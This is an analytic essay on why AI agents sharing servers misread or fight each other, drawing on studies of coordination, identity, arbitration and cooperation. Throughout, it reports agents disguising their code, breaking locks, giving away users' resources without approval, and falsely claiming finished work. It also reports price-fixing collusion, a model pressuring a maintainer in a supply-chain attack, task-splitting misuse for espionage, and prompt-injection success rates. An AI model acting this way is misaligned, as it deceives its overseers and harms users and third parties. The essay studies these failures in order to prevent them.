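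An agent can do well on this test without realising that the lies are deliberate. A scout with a broken sensor would also contradict the others, and ignoring its reports would be just as sensible. The test therefore measures whether a model notices that a source is unreliable, but not whether it can work out why. An agent on a server needs to know why, because different causes call for different responses, such as repairing a faulty timer, talking to a peer or locking out an intruder.

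Anthropic's other test, the hidden profile, requires agents to believe a claim that only one of them makes. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, for example in a hiring decision, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the worse option, but facts known only to individual members should lead them to choose the better one.

A majority of the group chose the better option in about 85 percent of 400 episodes with Mythos 5, and in 17 to 36 percent with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the groups must have failed to share the facts or to weigh what they heard properly. The weakest groups did worse than they would have by guessing, since four members who each tossed a coin would give the better option at least three votes in 31 percent of episodes.

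To succeed, an agent has to realise that the others lack its information and that this information is decisive. It also has to keep pressing the point after the others have started to agree, and they have to take a single dissenter seriously. Anthropic notes that human groups fail in the same way, by settling on what everyone already knows. Suppose two agents on a server have told each other that an intruder is at work, and a third explains that it has orders to install Go. The third agent has the decisive fact, but most of the models Anthropic tested might not listen to it.

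### Do models know more than they use?

According to Anthropic, models have abstract knowledge that sources have their own incentives and that agreement isn't necessarily evidence, but they don't tend to apply it unprompted. A driver may similarly pass a written exam on checking blind spots but still change lanes without looking. If so, teaching models these facts again wouldn't fix the problem.

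The two tests support only half of this conclusion, because they show how well the models acted and Anthropic reports no separate test of what the models knew. Researchers could test this by pausing a scout episode halfway and asking the agent which scout is unreliable. A Sonnet model that named the liar but kept following its reports would lack the disposition. If it couldn't name the liar, it would have missed the contradictions, and general advice to be sceptical might not help it much. Mythos 5 did well on both tests without prompting, so it seems to have at least part of the disposition that Anthropic calls missing.

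Other studies suggest that models often don't use information available to them, even when no other agent is involved. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete task solutions where agents were likely to find them. They tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and fine-tuned versions of Command A Reasoning.

In one benchmark of command-line tasks, agents discovered the solution in 79 to 81 percent of runs but opened or used it in 37 to 50 percent. In a second benchmark, of everyday tasks such as managing emails and calendars, the documentation mentioned a command that returned the complete solution. The gpt-oss-120b agent saw this documentation in 97.5 percent of runs but used the command in 0.5 percent.

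More reasoning helped with the command-line tasks. gpt-oss-120b followed up on 18 percent of the solutions it had seen at the lowest reasoning setting and 46 percent at the highest. More reasoning made almost no difference in the everyday tasks. Instructions to investigate every file also helped, but even with the best settings, the agents ignored most of the solutions they found. Agents with a dedicated editing tool were less likely to look at the solution than agents with only a command line. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with the tool start editing without first examining their surroundings.

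More reasoning made agents use the ready-made solution more often. This is some evidence against another possible reason for not using it, which is that it looks like cheating, since one might expect more reasoning to make agents more scrupulous. If that reason did explain the results, they would be weak evidence of how agents treat a message from a neighbour.

These results bear on the earlier calculation, which assumed that an agent would take into account a commit note identifying its neighbour as a peer. A real agent might list recent commits while looking for something else, get the neighbour's note in the output, and go on defending its files as if it had never seen the note, even though the note was in its record.

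### Looking for a hostile attribution bias

Psychologists have studied a similar error in children since Kenneth Dodge's work in 1980. Aggressive children are more likely than others to interpret an ambiguous provocation as hostile, a tendency called the hostile attribution bias. *Attributional and attentional bias in children with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits* reports that a recent review linked this bias more consistently to reactive aggression, which responds to a perceived provocation, than to proactive aggression, which serves some other goal.

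Researchers usually test for the bias with short stories. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, children imagined that another child had ruined their drawing and said why they thought the child had done it. They weren't told whether it was an accident. The researchers classified 15 percent of the answers as hostile and 58 percent as benign. Similarly, an agent that finds its file overwritten may not know whether it was an accident.

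The wording of the question can affect the result. In *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, just over two thirds of four-year-olds interpreted such stories as hostile. The researchers thought this might be partly because they had asked whether the character was mean instead of asking an open question. Asking a language model whether someone is obstructing it might similarly inflate the rate of hostile interpretations.

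Aggression alone doesn't show that an agent has a hostile attribution bias. Crick and Dodge proposed in 1994 that people respond to others in six steps. *Is the association between childhood maltreatment and aggressive behavior mediated by hostile attribution bias in women?*, a study of twins and siblings, lists them: people take in social cues, interpret them, form a goal, recall possible responses, select one and carry it out. A bias at any step makes aggression more likely. The agents in *ClashBench* that killed a running task to free a resource may have interpreted the situation correctly and gone wrong only when they selected a response.

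A search found no studies that directly test language models for a hostile attribution bias. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) uses language models only to score people's answers. In studies of people, aggressive children see more hostility than other children do in the same event. Anthropic's shared-server test doesn't show that the more suspicious models were also more aggressive, because all the Claude models assumed deliberate obstruction, including those that later made peace.

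### Models that see less malice than people do

The closest evidence suggests that models are not generally biased towards seeing hostility. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Models rated, on a six-point scale, how much the doctor wanted to do the right thing, help others, benefit personally or harm someone.

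Wu and Shi ran the story on Gemma 4 12B and on Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. They also had earlier results for GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 8B. When the doctor reported the fraud, all ten models rated intent to harm lower than people did, by 0.08 to 2.35 points.

The models might have suspected malice but avoided saying so, since developers train them to be polite. Wu and Shi tested this in Gemma, whose internal activity they could read. They trained simple detectors, called linear probes, on texts that state a person's motive, and applied them just before Gemma gave its rating. The probes detected little sign of intent to harm, and the difference between their reading and Gemma's stated rating was too small to distinguish from chance. As far as such probes can show, Gemma wasn't concealing a suspicion.

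People explained, in their own words, the behaviour of an insurance employee in a similar story. Between 8.5 and 16.3 percent of them mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, depending on the version of the story. Gemma mentioned this in at most 1 percent of its answers. Adding a sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised Gemma's figure to between 55 and 93 percent, while adding an equally long sentence about moving an armchair kept it at 7 percent or less.

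Gemma readily inferred malice once it had a reason to. On a server, unknown accounts with administrator rights or a script that keeps killing processes can give a model such a reason. A model that is charitable towards a whistleblower may still be quick to suspect another agent on the same server.

The two situations also differ in who is judging whom. Wu and Shi's models were bystanders judging a person, who in most versions had exposed a fraud. An agent on a server is judging another user of the server, probably a program, that has just ruined the agent's work. A model could be less charitable because it was harmed, or because it believes the other party isn't human.

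### Blaming a partner and favouring one's own group

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied how agents assign blame when they have a stake in the outcome. They paired 800 agents, all based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in a simulated search for food. Each partner picked one of nine numbered locations, with higher numbers meaning more food but more danger from a predator. The pair went to the midpoint between their choices and shared the gain or loss. Each agent then divided the credit for a success, or the blame for an attack, between itself and its partner.

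People who had played the same game claimed a share of the credit for successes that was 8.1 percentage points larger than the share of the blame they accepted for failures. The agents were less self-serving, with a difference of 3.1 points. This is some evidence against the idea that a language model blames others as soon as its own results suffer. But the partners shared every gain and loss, and neither had a reason to harm the other. An agent could blame its partner for taking too much risk without suspecting it of bad intentions.

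The agents' judgements also had little to do with how they treated their partners. People who gave more weight to their partner's outcomes were less self-serving when they assigned responsibility. This link was weaker among agents, and disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. People also adjusted their choices in response to their partner's latest move, but the agents did not detectably do so. An agent may therefore assign blame fairly when asked and still respond little to what its partner does.

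In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied how beliefs about the other party affect an agent's behaviour. They had 64 gpt-4o-mini agents play students and randomly split them into two groups. Each agent then divided points between two other students by choosing one of 13 options. In one version, option 7 gave both students 12 points, while option 1 gave the first 18 and the second 6.

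When both students belonged to the same group, the agents chose options close to 7 on average. When only the first student belonged to the agent's own group, the average fell to 4.2, which favoured that group. In another condition, where the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the average was 6.7 and the favouritism disappeared.

If other models behave like this, an agent might treat a neighbour worse because it takes the neighbour for a program, even if it doesn't think the neighbour is hostile. The Mythos Preview agent that hesitated to lock out "real colleagues" may have been making a similar distinction. But Wang and colleagues measured how agents share points, not how they explain others' actions. They also tested only one small, older model, in a version of a famous psychology experiment from 1970. The model may have reproduced the human result because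 its training data described the experiment.

A direct test could adapt the story of the ruined drawing. Researchers would show a model a short server log in which a file returns to its old contents, and ask, without suggesting an answer, why this might have happened. They would vary whether the file belongs to the model or to a stranger, and whether the other users are people or programs. If models named hostile causes more often for their own files, that would suggest that being harmed themselves makes them more suspicious. They could then put the same models on a shared server and see whether those that named hostile causes most often were also the quickest to lock others out.

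## Does telling agents about each other prevent the conflict?

If agents are poor at working out what other agents are doing, someone could tell them. An agent on a shared server may lack four pieces of information, each of which would prevent a different mistake.

| The agent doesn't know | Mistake it may make | What remains open once it knows |
|---|---|---|
| That other agents are present | Blaming a fault or a safety control for what another agent did | Whether the other agent is a peer or an intruder |
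| Who they are and for whom they act | Taking a colleague's agent for an intruder | Whether the colleague's agent means to obstruct it |
| What orders they have | Taking a side effect of another task for its purpose | Which task should give way |
| Who has authority to settle a clash | Trying to win, or making a deal with the other agents, instead of asking | Whether that person answers in time |

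The mathematics agents that blamed a guardrail for killing their processes didn't know other agents were working alongside them. The Rust agent that proposed a performance contest knew what its rivals were building, but it wrongly treated the choice of programming language as the agents' to make. An agent can therefore understand what another is doing and still fight it because it doesn't know who should decide.

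### Two requests for the same code

The most detailed evidence comes from Mediratta and colleagues, who gave agents some of this information step by step. They built 155 pairs of programming requests from eleven open-source projects. One request in each pair came from an existing benchmark, and the other was something a second developer might want from the same code. They kept a contradictory pair only if each request had a working solution, mechanically combining the two solutions failed, and a third solution satisfied both requests.

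Two agents then worked at the same time on separate copies of the code. The researchers combined the results in up to three ways and counted a success if any combination met both requests. The table shows the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. The other columns average the results of three open-weight models, each run in two agent programs, on all 155 pairs.

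| What each agent has | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own request only | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Also knows a peer exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Can also exchange messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Also has the peer's request | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |

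Knowing that a peer existed made little difference. Opus 4.8 improved by five contradictory pairs, which could be chance, and the open-weight average didn't change. Messages helped the open-weight models a little, but raised the cost on contradictory pairs by roughly a quarter. Results on contradictory pairs improved much more when each agent received its peer's request word for word. Opus 4.8 then came within three pairs of a single agent that had both requests from the start.

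In this condition, the researchers told the agents about each other's orders and also instructed them to communicate and solve both problems together. An agent that has only its own request may not see its peer's request as its responsibility, but this instruction makes it part of the agent's job. The study therefore can't separate the effect of knowing the peer's orders from the effect of having a new goal. On the migration server, an operator could reveal all three orders but couldn't sensibly tell the agents to fulfil all three.

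The study measured lost work and not hostile readings.

### Why a message may change nothing

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that knew they were teammates and could message each other. In each of 652 tasks, two agents had to add different features to the same code. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent adding both features. Agents used up to a fifth of their actions to communicate, but preventing them from messaging did not significantly change their success rate.

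The messages did reduce collisions between edits. Collisions occurred in 29.4 percent of the runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5 percent of the others. But agents could agree on where to work without agreeing on what to build. In one run, they divided up the lines of a file correctly but never discussed which values their code should use, so the code failed. Two agents on a server could similarly agree on who edits which file and never mention that their instructions conflict.

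Newer models seem better at choosing what to discuss. In Mediratta and colleagues' study, 88 percent of Opus 4.8's conversations about contradictory pairs addressed the contested code, and 59 percent reached a concrete agreement. But the agents never read about a third of their messages, and read only 21 to 23 percent before their first edit, because they checked mainly at the start and end of a turn. On a shared server, an agent that checks messages this rarely may retaliate before it sees its neighbour's explanation.

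An agent may also read a message and act as if it hadn't. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42 percent of the failures to this. They suspect that developers train models to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent working in a separate copy of the code can't check what its partner says it has changed. This explanation is a hypothesis, since an agent that paid no attention to the message would behave the same way, and other agents have ignored complete solutions they found in their own environment.

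Nor would more trust always have helped. In another 32 percent of the failures, agents didn't do what they had promised. One announced, with a checkmark, that it had added a piece of code that turned out to be missing. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents exchange things a partner can check, such as the exact definition of a function. (The remaining 26 percent were failures of communication itself, such as unanswered questions.)

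Talking may also fail when the agents' requests are incompatible, which neither study tested because every pair of requests had a joint solution. When only one backend can run, the Rust agent learns from an honest message that the Go agent is a rival. The message can correct a belief that the Go agent is malicious, but it can't resolve the conflict over which language to use.

Anthropic's migration test is the only one of these studies in which agents interpreted each other as hostile. Agents in that test sometimes stopped fighting after explaining their goals to each other. But the agents chose whether to explain, and those already inclined to make peace may have been more likely to do so. Chupilkin's war games don't show that messages help either, because the rate of war fell before any agent had read one.

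### Five agents and one machine

Agents can also compete even when they know about each other from the start. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe et al., 2026), five agents took turns on a single machine. Each had to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation, and could do so only by running things on the machine. In the basic version, each agent had 25 minutes per task and a starting budget of 1,000 credits.

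Before the machine was assigned, each agent made a bid stating which place in the queue it wanted, how long it wanted the machine, and what it would pay. The agents could then negotiate in private messages before voting on the order. Bids were public, but the researchers told agents to keep their deadlines and remaining credits to themselves.

The researchers had told the agents to use bids as the main basis for the order, but agents running newer models added rules of their own. Language models classified the rounds and found that Opus 5 agents traded a concession now for one later in 19 percent of them and appealed to reputation in 30 percent. One agent kept an earlier deal because "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". GLM-5.3 agents traded concessions in 18 percent of rounds when they could remember earlier rounds and in none when they couldn't. Older and smaller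 models mostly relied on simple conventions such as letting the shortest job go first.

Good relations between two agents can disadvantage a third. Agents favoured a coalition partner over an outsider with a similar claim in up to 6 percent of rounds, depending on the model. Some alliances later broke down into bidding wars. Agents also gave up better slots to honour deals their users had never approved, much as agents in the migration test gave up their users' projects. Kumar and colleagues haven't established whether this bargaining helped the agents as a group get more done.

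The agents bargained over the machine instead of fighting for it, but this may have been due more to the scheduler than to what they knew about each other. An agent couldn't run any command outside its slot, so it couldn't stop another agent's work even if it thought that agent was hostile. The study doesn't measure whether any agent thought so.

### Keeping agents out of each other's way

Giving each agent a separate workspace is the simplest way to stop agents from overwriting each other's files. An agent then doesn't need to judge why another agent might do so. Separate workspaces would have kept the mathematics agents from disrupting each other's files, although the agents would still have competed for the shared limit on requests.

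Separate workspaces postpone some clashes instead of resolving them. Mediratta and colleagues examined contradictory failures among Opus 4.8 agents working in parallel. In 58 percent of them, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no combination passed both sets. Whoever combines the code sees the two proposals side by side, which may look much less like an attack than a file that keeps changing back. This is untested, since the study measured only whether the code worked.

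Agents can also take turns. When a second Opus 4.8 agent started from the first one's finished code, success on contradictory pairs rose from 16 to 54 percent at about the same cost. The open-weight models improved from 19 to 60 percent. The agents did this without exchanging messages. Giving each agent a second turn raised the cost by more than half and didn't improve the results. Taking turns is impractical for large groups because each agent has to wait for all the agents before it to finish.

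On a server, a lock can make agents take turns by reserving a resource for one agent at a time. But it can't enforce turns if agents can delete it, and agents in *ClashBench* often broke locks. The scheduler in *SCARCE* was stronger because it controlled access to the machine itself. It also limited the length of each slot, which matters because agents tend to hold locks for too long, according to a report by the software company Cursor that Kumar and colleagues cite. Neither *ClashBench* nor *SCARCE* tested whether locks make agents less likely to see each other as hostile. An agent that doesn't know why a file is locked might even take the lock as a sign of hostility.

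An ownership record, which states who may change what, could provide that explanation. When Opus 4.8 agents knew each other's requests, they assigned an owner to the contested code in 85 percent of their conversations about contradictory pairs. Edits collided in 18 percent of these runs, compared with 67 percent when agents could talk but didn't have each other's requests. Runs with an assigned owner succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for runs without one. Some of that difference may be due to easier tasks, since agents probably agree on an owner more readily when the work is easy to divide. In 15 percent of the conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew. Here too, the researchers measured the code, not what the agents thought of each other.

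### Logs and identifiers

On the sales-report server, a log that records only the shared account can't show who changed the files. Separate accounts would show who did what, and could keep an agent from retaliating against the wrong neighbour. The log would have to be outside the agents' control, because agents in the migration test disguised their code as someone else's.

Knowing who made a change can also make matters worse. Mediratta and colleagues had agents take turns editing code and showed some of them a history of the other agent's edits. Agents with the history overwrote the other's work in 30 percent of handovers, compared with 15 percent without it. When each agent had two turns, the share of runs in which an agent redid work that the other had replaced rose from 15 to 39 percent. Agents without the history sometimes treated the other's code as existing behaviour to build on, while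 those with it often compared the edits with their own request, took them for failed attempts to fulfil it, and replaced them.

These agents seem to have mistaken their neighbour's work for errors rather than attacks, though this resembles the early part of a turf war. The researchers didn't measure suspicion directly. The agents could see from the history who had changed the code, but not what request the change was meant to fulfil. A log that recorded both might prevent the mistake, but the researchers didn't test one.

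Anyone reading a log needs a reliable way to tell agents apart. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed identifying individual instances of a system, because copies of one model may have different instructions, and an attacker may have hijacked one of them. On the migration server, the label "Claude" would have applied to all three agents.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further. It proposes giving each instance of an agent a unique identifier, which may carry other information. The identifier could link the agent to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. It could also carry a certificate stating, for example, what tools the agent can use or how much autonomy its user has authorised. Existing identifiers fall short. A login token for one online service doesn't identify an agent to other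 agents or link it to helpers it has created. Internet addresses can change, and several users may share one.

An identifier could change the earlier estimate for the three reverts, in which a peer was four times as likely as an intruder. Suppose 95 percent of peers have a valid identifier and an intruder has a 5 percent chance of stealing or forging one. If the log links the reverts to a valid identifier, the probability of an intruder falls from 20 to about 1 percent. If there is no identifier, it rises to 83 percent. If only half of peers had identifiers, a missing one would raise it to just 32 percent, so honest agents without identifiers will look more suspicious as identifiers become more common.

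Even a valid identifier shows only who an agent is, not what orders it has or whether it is trying to obstruct anyone. A certificate can be worthless if the issuer does no real checking. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One analysis found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. An attacker might also use identifiers to find valuable targets. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* is a proposal, so it doesn't test whether identifiers make agents less likely to see each other as hostile or reduce lost work.

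A displayed name doesn't prove that someone has authority. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave in a laboratory. They found that people could impersonate others to the agents, and that agents sometimes obeyed people who weren't their owners. So an agent that knows who may settle a conflict also needs a way to verify that orders come from that person.

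Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. *Agents of Chaos* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorisation and security as priorities. Three months earlier, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had concluded that it was too soon to tell whether proposed identity systems would work or be practical at scale, and listed cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering as open problems.

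A company can identify its own agents on its own server without a common standard, but agents from different companies need one because an identifier is useful only if others recognise it. Chan and colleagues note that tools for undoing an agent's actions don't depend on such wide adoption. These tools would not prevent an agent from mistaking another for an adversary, but they could limit the damage if it acted on that mistake.

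### A referee for the power grid

Before conflicting commands take effect, a referee can review them and decide what happens. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated power grid in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*. Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents had to agree on how to run the grid's diesel generators and batteries for one hour. The cost agent requested 0.6 megawatts from the generators and 0.34 megawatts from the batteries. To save fuel for emergencies, the resilience agent requested no diesel power and asked for the batteries to charge at 0.34 megawatts.

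The researchers compared three ways to settle this. The agents could negotiate directly, go through a third agent that acted as mediator, or submit their requests to a program with a fixed rule. The program starts with the average of the two requests, then invites new ones and calculates a weighted average:

c = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the agents' current requests. Each agent's weight w is the distance from its opening request to the previous compromise, divided by the distance from its current request to that compromise. An agent that has moved halfway towards the compromise therefore has a weight of 2.

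In an example that treats the generators as one device and the batteries as another, the first compromise is 0.3 megawatts of diesel and no use of the batteries. If the cost agent then accepts 0.3 for diesel but still wants full battery discharge, and the resilience agent doesn't move, the cost agent's weight rises to 1.34. The new compromise is 0.17 megawatts of diesel and 0.05 of battery discharge, so the cost agent has gained something on the batteries by giving way on diesel. If the two agents disagreed about only one number, the extra weight would exactly cancel the concession, leaving the compromise unchanged. The rule therefore works best when each agent can concede something it cares less about.

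The researchers ran each method 20 times and scored each agent's results from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible outcome for that agent.

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed rule | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Average of opening requests | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Direct negotiation had the highest combined score, but its results varied most from run to run. Poudel and colleagues also conclude that the more structured methods were fairer. The average scores don't show this, since the gap between the agents' averages was 0.07 for both direct negotiation and the fixed rule, and 0.12 for the mediator. Direct negotiation could still be less fair in individual runs if it didn't always favour the same agent.

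Another advantage of the fixed rule is that it always produces a decision. In one run, the resilience agent refused to let the batteries discharge, and the two sides still disagreed after ten rounds. The program then imposed its latest compromise. Every command had to pass through the program, so neither agent could escalate by overriding the compromise or undoing the other's settings, whatever it thought of the other agent.

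The experiment doesn't show whether a referee makes agents less likely to read each other as hostile, because the researchers didn't look for that. All the trials also used the same simulated hour. In its published instructions, the cost agent was warned that it would be excluded in future if it didn't reach an agreement within ten rounds, which may have made it more willing to compromise.

Power is also easier to divide than a choice of programming language, because there is no average of Rust and Go. A referee on the migration server would have to choose one, and telling an agent to act as the boss may not be enough. When Anthropic made one agent the CEO of the swarms that built fantasy games and told the others to take its assignments, the results barely changed. Those agents shared a goal, so the CEO had no incompatible orders to resolve. The referee on the migration server would need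 control over what gets installed, so that it could keep the original Python backend running until someone with authority over all three projects picked a language.

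## Can agents give others the benefit of the doubt without becoming easy to exploit?

On a server without a referee, an agent that finds its files restored may have to act before it knows who restored them. Suppose it is sure that another agent did it, and that this is either an intruder or a peer with its own orders. If it uses force against a peer, for example by disabling the peer's account, the lost work costs 50. If it ignores an intruder, the damage costs 100. Using force against an intruder and leaving a peer alone cost nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

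If p is the probability that the other agent is an intruder, the expected costs are

force: 50(1 − p)

ignore: 100p

Using force leads to less expected harm when p is above 1/3. In general, the threshold is the harm of attacking a peer divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of ignoring an intruder. An agent may therefore be right to use force against a neighbour that is probably innocent, if ignoring an intruder would be much worse than attacking a peer.

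Suppose the agent can also pause and ask a human, which always settles the matter but causes a loss of 5 from the delay. Asking has a lower expected loss than ignoring when p is above 5 percent, and a lower expected loss than force when p is below 90 percent.

| Probability of an intruder | Cost of ignoring | Cost of force | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 48.5 | 5 |
| 20% | 20 | 40 | 5 |
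| 33.3% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 5 |
| 97% | 97 | 1.5 | 5 |

In the earlier example of three reverts, an agent that considered all the explanations put the probability of an intruder at about 20 percent, so it should ask. An agent that never considered a peer put the probability at 97 percent, so it will use force without asking the question that would have revealed its mistake. A rule that agents must always ask before using force would prevent this. The rule wastes 3.5 by the second agent's estimate, but saves 35 by the first agent's better estimate.

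An agent that gives little weight to its neighbours' losses also has little reason to ask. If it counts a peer's loss of 50 as only 5, it never rates force as worse than asking, and it will use force whenever the probability of an intruder is above about 5 percent. Teaching it to judge its neighbours more accurately would help only if it became almost certain they were harmless.

### When the answer is slow or never comes

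An intruder can do damage while the agent waits for a human to answer. Suppose it does 40 of its 100 points of damage in that time. The expected loss from asking is then 5 + 40p points, so asking is the best choice only when p, the probability that the other agent is an intruder, is between about 8 and 50 percent. If the intruder can do 85 points of damage before the answer arrives, asking is never better than both alternatives.

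Now suppose delay does no harm, but the human answers only some of the time. An agent that gets no answer has lost 5 and still has to choose between force and ignoring. If the human answers half the time, asking is best between 10 and 80 percent. If the human answers less than 15 percent of the time, asking is never worthwhile.

Agents faced an extreme version of this in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest in which AI models run competing vending machines. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), agents could email the management, but every email got the same automated reply, which said the report "may or may not be acted upon". Nobody ever intervened, and by the calculation above, an agent that knew this would stop asking.

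An agent that can't wait for an answer may still have better options than attacking. A private backup that reduces the damage from an intruder from 100 to 40 threatens no one, and it raises the probability of an intruder needed to justify force from 33 to 56 percent. The agent could also suspend the other account for an hour instead of deleting it. If suspension stops an intruder but does a harm of only 10 to an innocent peer, its expected loss is 8 when the probability of an intruder is 20 percent, compared with 13 for asking the slow human. But because suspension does less harm, an agent that can't ask should use it whenever that probability is above 9 percent. Agents would therefore suspend innocent peers more often than they would attack them, and a peer might see the suspension as the start of a fight.

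### Impostors and hidden instructions

The calculation assumes that the answer really comes from the person in charge. An intruder who can impersonate that person, as researchers did in *Agents of Chaos*, can answer the agent's request for permission and has no need to hide from it.

An agent may also be unable to tell that it is helping an attacker. Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude for a cyber espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude break the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then gave them to other Claude agents, each of which saw only its own part. More suspicion would have helped only if the agents had also refused a great deal of ordinary work.

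A reputable developer doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe either. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that Mythos 5 had attempted a real supply-chain attack (putting malicious code into software that others rely on) during a cybersecurity test. Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept the code. The same model ended 98 percent of its turf wars in a truce, so an agent that makes peace with copies of itself may still be dangerous to others.

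Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports how often such attacks succeeded against agents using a web browser. Professional testers had prepared attacks for 129 environments, and each model faced ten attempts per environment. The table gives the results for models that reasoned before acting.

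| Model | No added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

The safeguards work separately from the model's own judgement. One checks the material an agent receives for hidden instructions, and another blocks potentially dangerous actions before they take effect. With both in place, even Opus 4.8, which was easy to manipulate without them, followed hidden instructions in only one of 1,290 attempts. A company may be able to protect a trusting agent without making it more suspicious. But these tests used a fixed set of attacks, and none involved a rival agent on the same server.

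Anderson also cites research that found it is currently easy to mitigate the spread of misaligned ideas between agents, but he thinks the experiments may not have reproduced how such ideas spread in real groups.

### When agents get along too well

Agents that trust each other too much can also harm people outside their group. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand competition, a game in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

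Such an agreement can hold because a seller that breaks it may lose more later than it gains at first. For example, say three sellers buy a product for 10, and 30 customers per round all buy from the cheapest seller, splitting evenly if prices are equal. If everyone charges 14, each seller earns 40 per round. A seller that drops its price to 13 gets all the customers and earns 90, but if the others then sell at cost from the next round on, it earns nothing more. Undercutting gains the seller 50 once and loses it 40 in every later round, so it doesn't pay if the sellers expect at least two more rounds.

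The threat of retaliation can protect a truce between agents on a server, just as it can protect a cartel. Agents in a cartel have also identified their common interest, communicated honestly and avoided a destructive fight, but their customers pay higher prices as a result.

Anthropic reports that agents colluded even without a private channel, by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public board. This is weaker evidence of collusion than the explicit agreements, because sellers with identical costs would also end up with identical prices if they competed as hard as they could. How strongly the matching suggests collusion depends on how far the prices were above wholesale, which Anthropic doesn't specify.

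The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a more serious example of the same failure. According to Anderson, some of those agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it.

### Teaching agents to care about and anticipate others

Researchers have tried to train agents to cooperate by changing what they value. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes and colleagues adapted a formula from economics in which players dislike unequal results. For two players, the value that player i places on a result is

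uᵢ = rᵢ − α max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is its own reward and rⱼ is the other player's. The α term acts like envy, because it lowers the value of results in which the other player has more. The β term acts like guilt, because it lowers the value of results in which the player itself has more.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a lone defector gets 5 and its victim gets 0. A player with guilt β = 0.5 and no envy values this result at 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation. Guilt therefore turns the game into a stag hunt, in which the player has no greedy reason to defect and will cooperate if it thinks the other player is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate.

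A selfish player can exploit this by cooperating 70 percent of the time. The guilty player will keep cooperating and average 2.1 points per round, while the selfish player averages 3.6. Adding a little envy, with α = 0.2, prevents this by raising the guilty player's threshold for cooperating to 80 percent. But the guilty player will then also defect against a well-meaning partner that it thinks is 75 percent likely to cooperate.

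Hughes and colleagues used longer games. In one, players had to spend time cleaning a river so that apples would grow, and guilt helped because it immediately penalised players that ate while others cleaned. In another, apples stopped growing back if players harvested too many. Envy helped there because envious players punished those that took too much.

Foerster and colleagues took a different approach in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018). Their agents keep their selfish goals but take into account that their own behaviour will change what the other agent learns. In the share-or-guard game, suppose an agent shares with probability x and its neighbour with probability y. The agent's average payoff is

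V = 2 − 2x + y + 3xy

An ordinary learner calculates the rate at which V changes with x when y is fixed, which is 3y − 2. If both agents currently share 60 percent of the time, the rate is −0.2, so both learn to guard more.

An agent that anticipates its neighbour's learning adds a second term. If the neighbour changes its own probability by η times the slope of its payoff, each unit increase in x makes its next change larger by 3η. Each unit increase in y raises the agent's payoff by 1 + 3x. The full expression is

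(3y − 2) + (1 + 3x) × 3η

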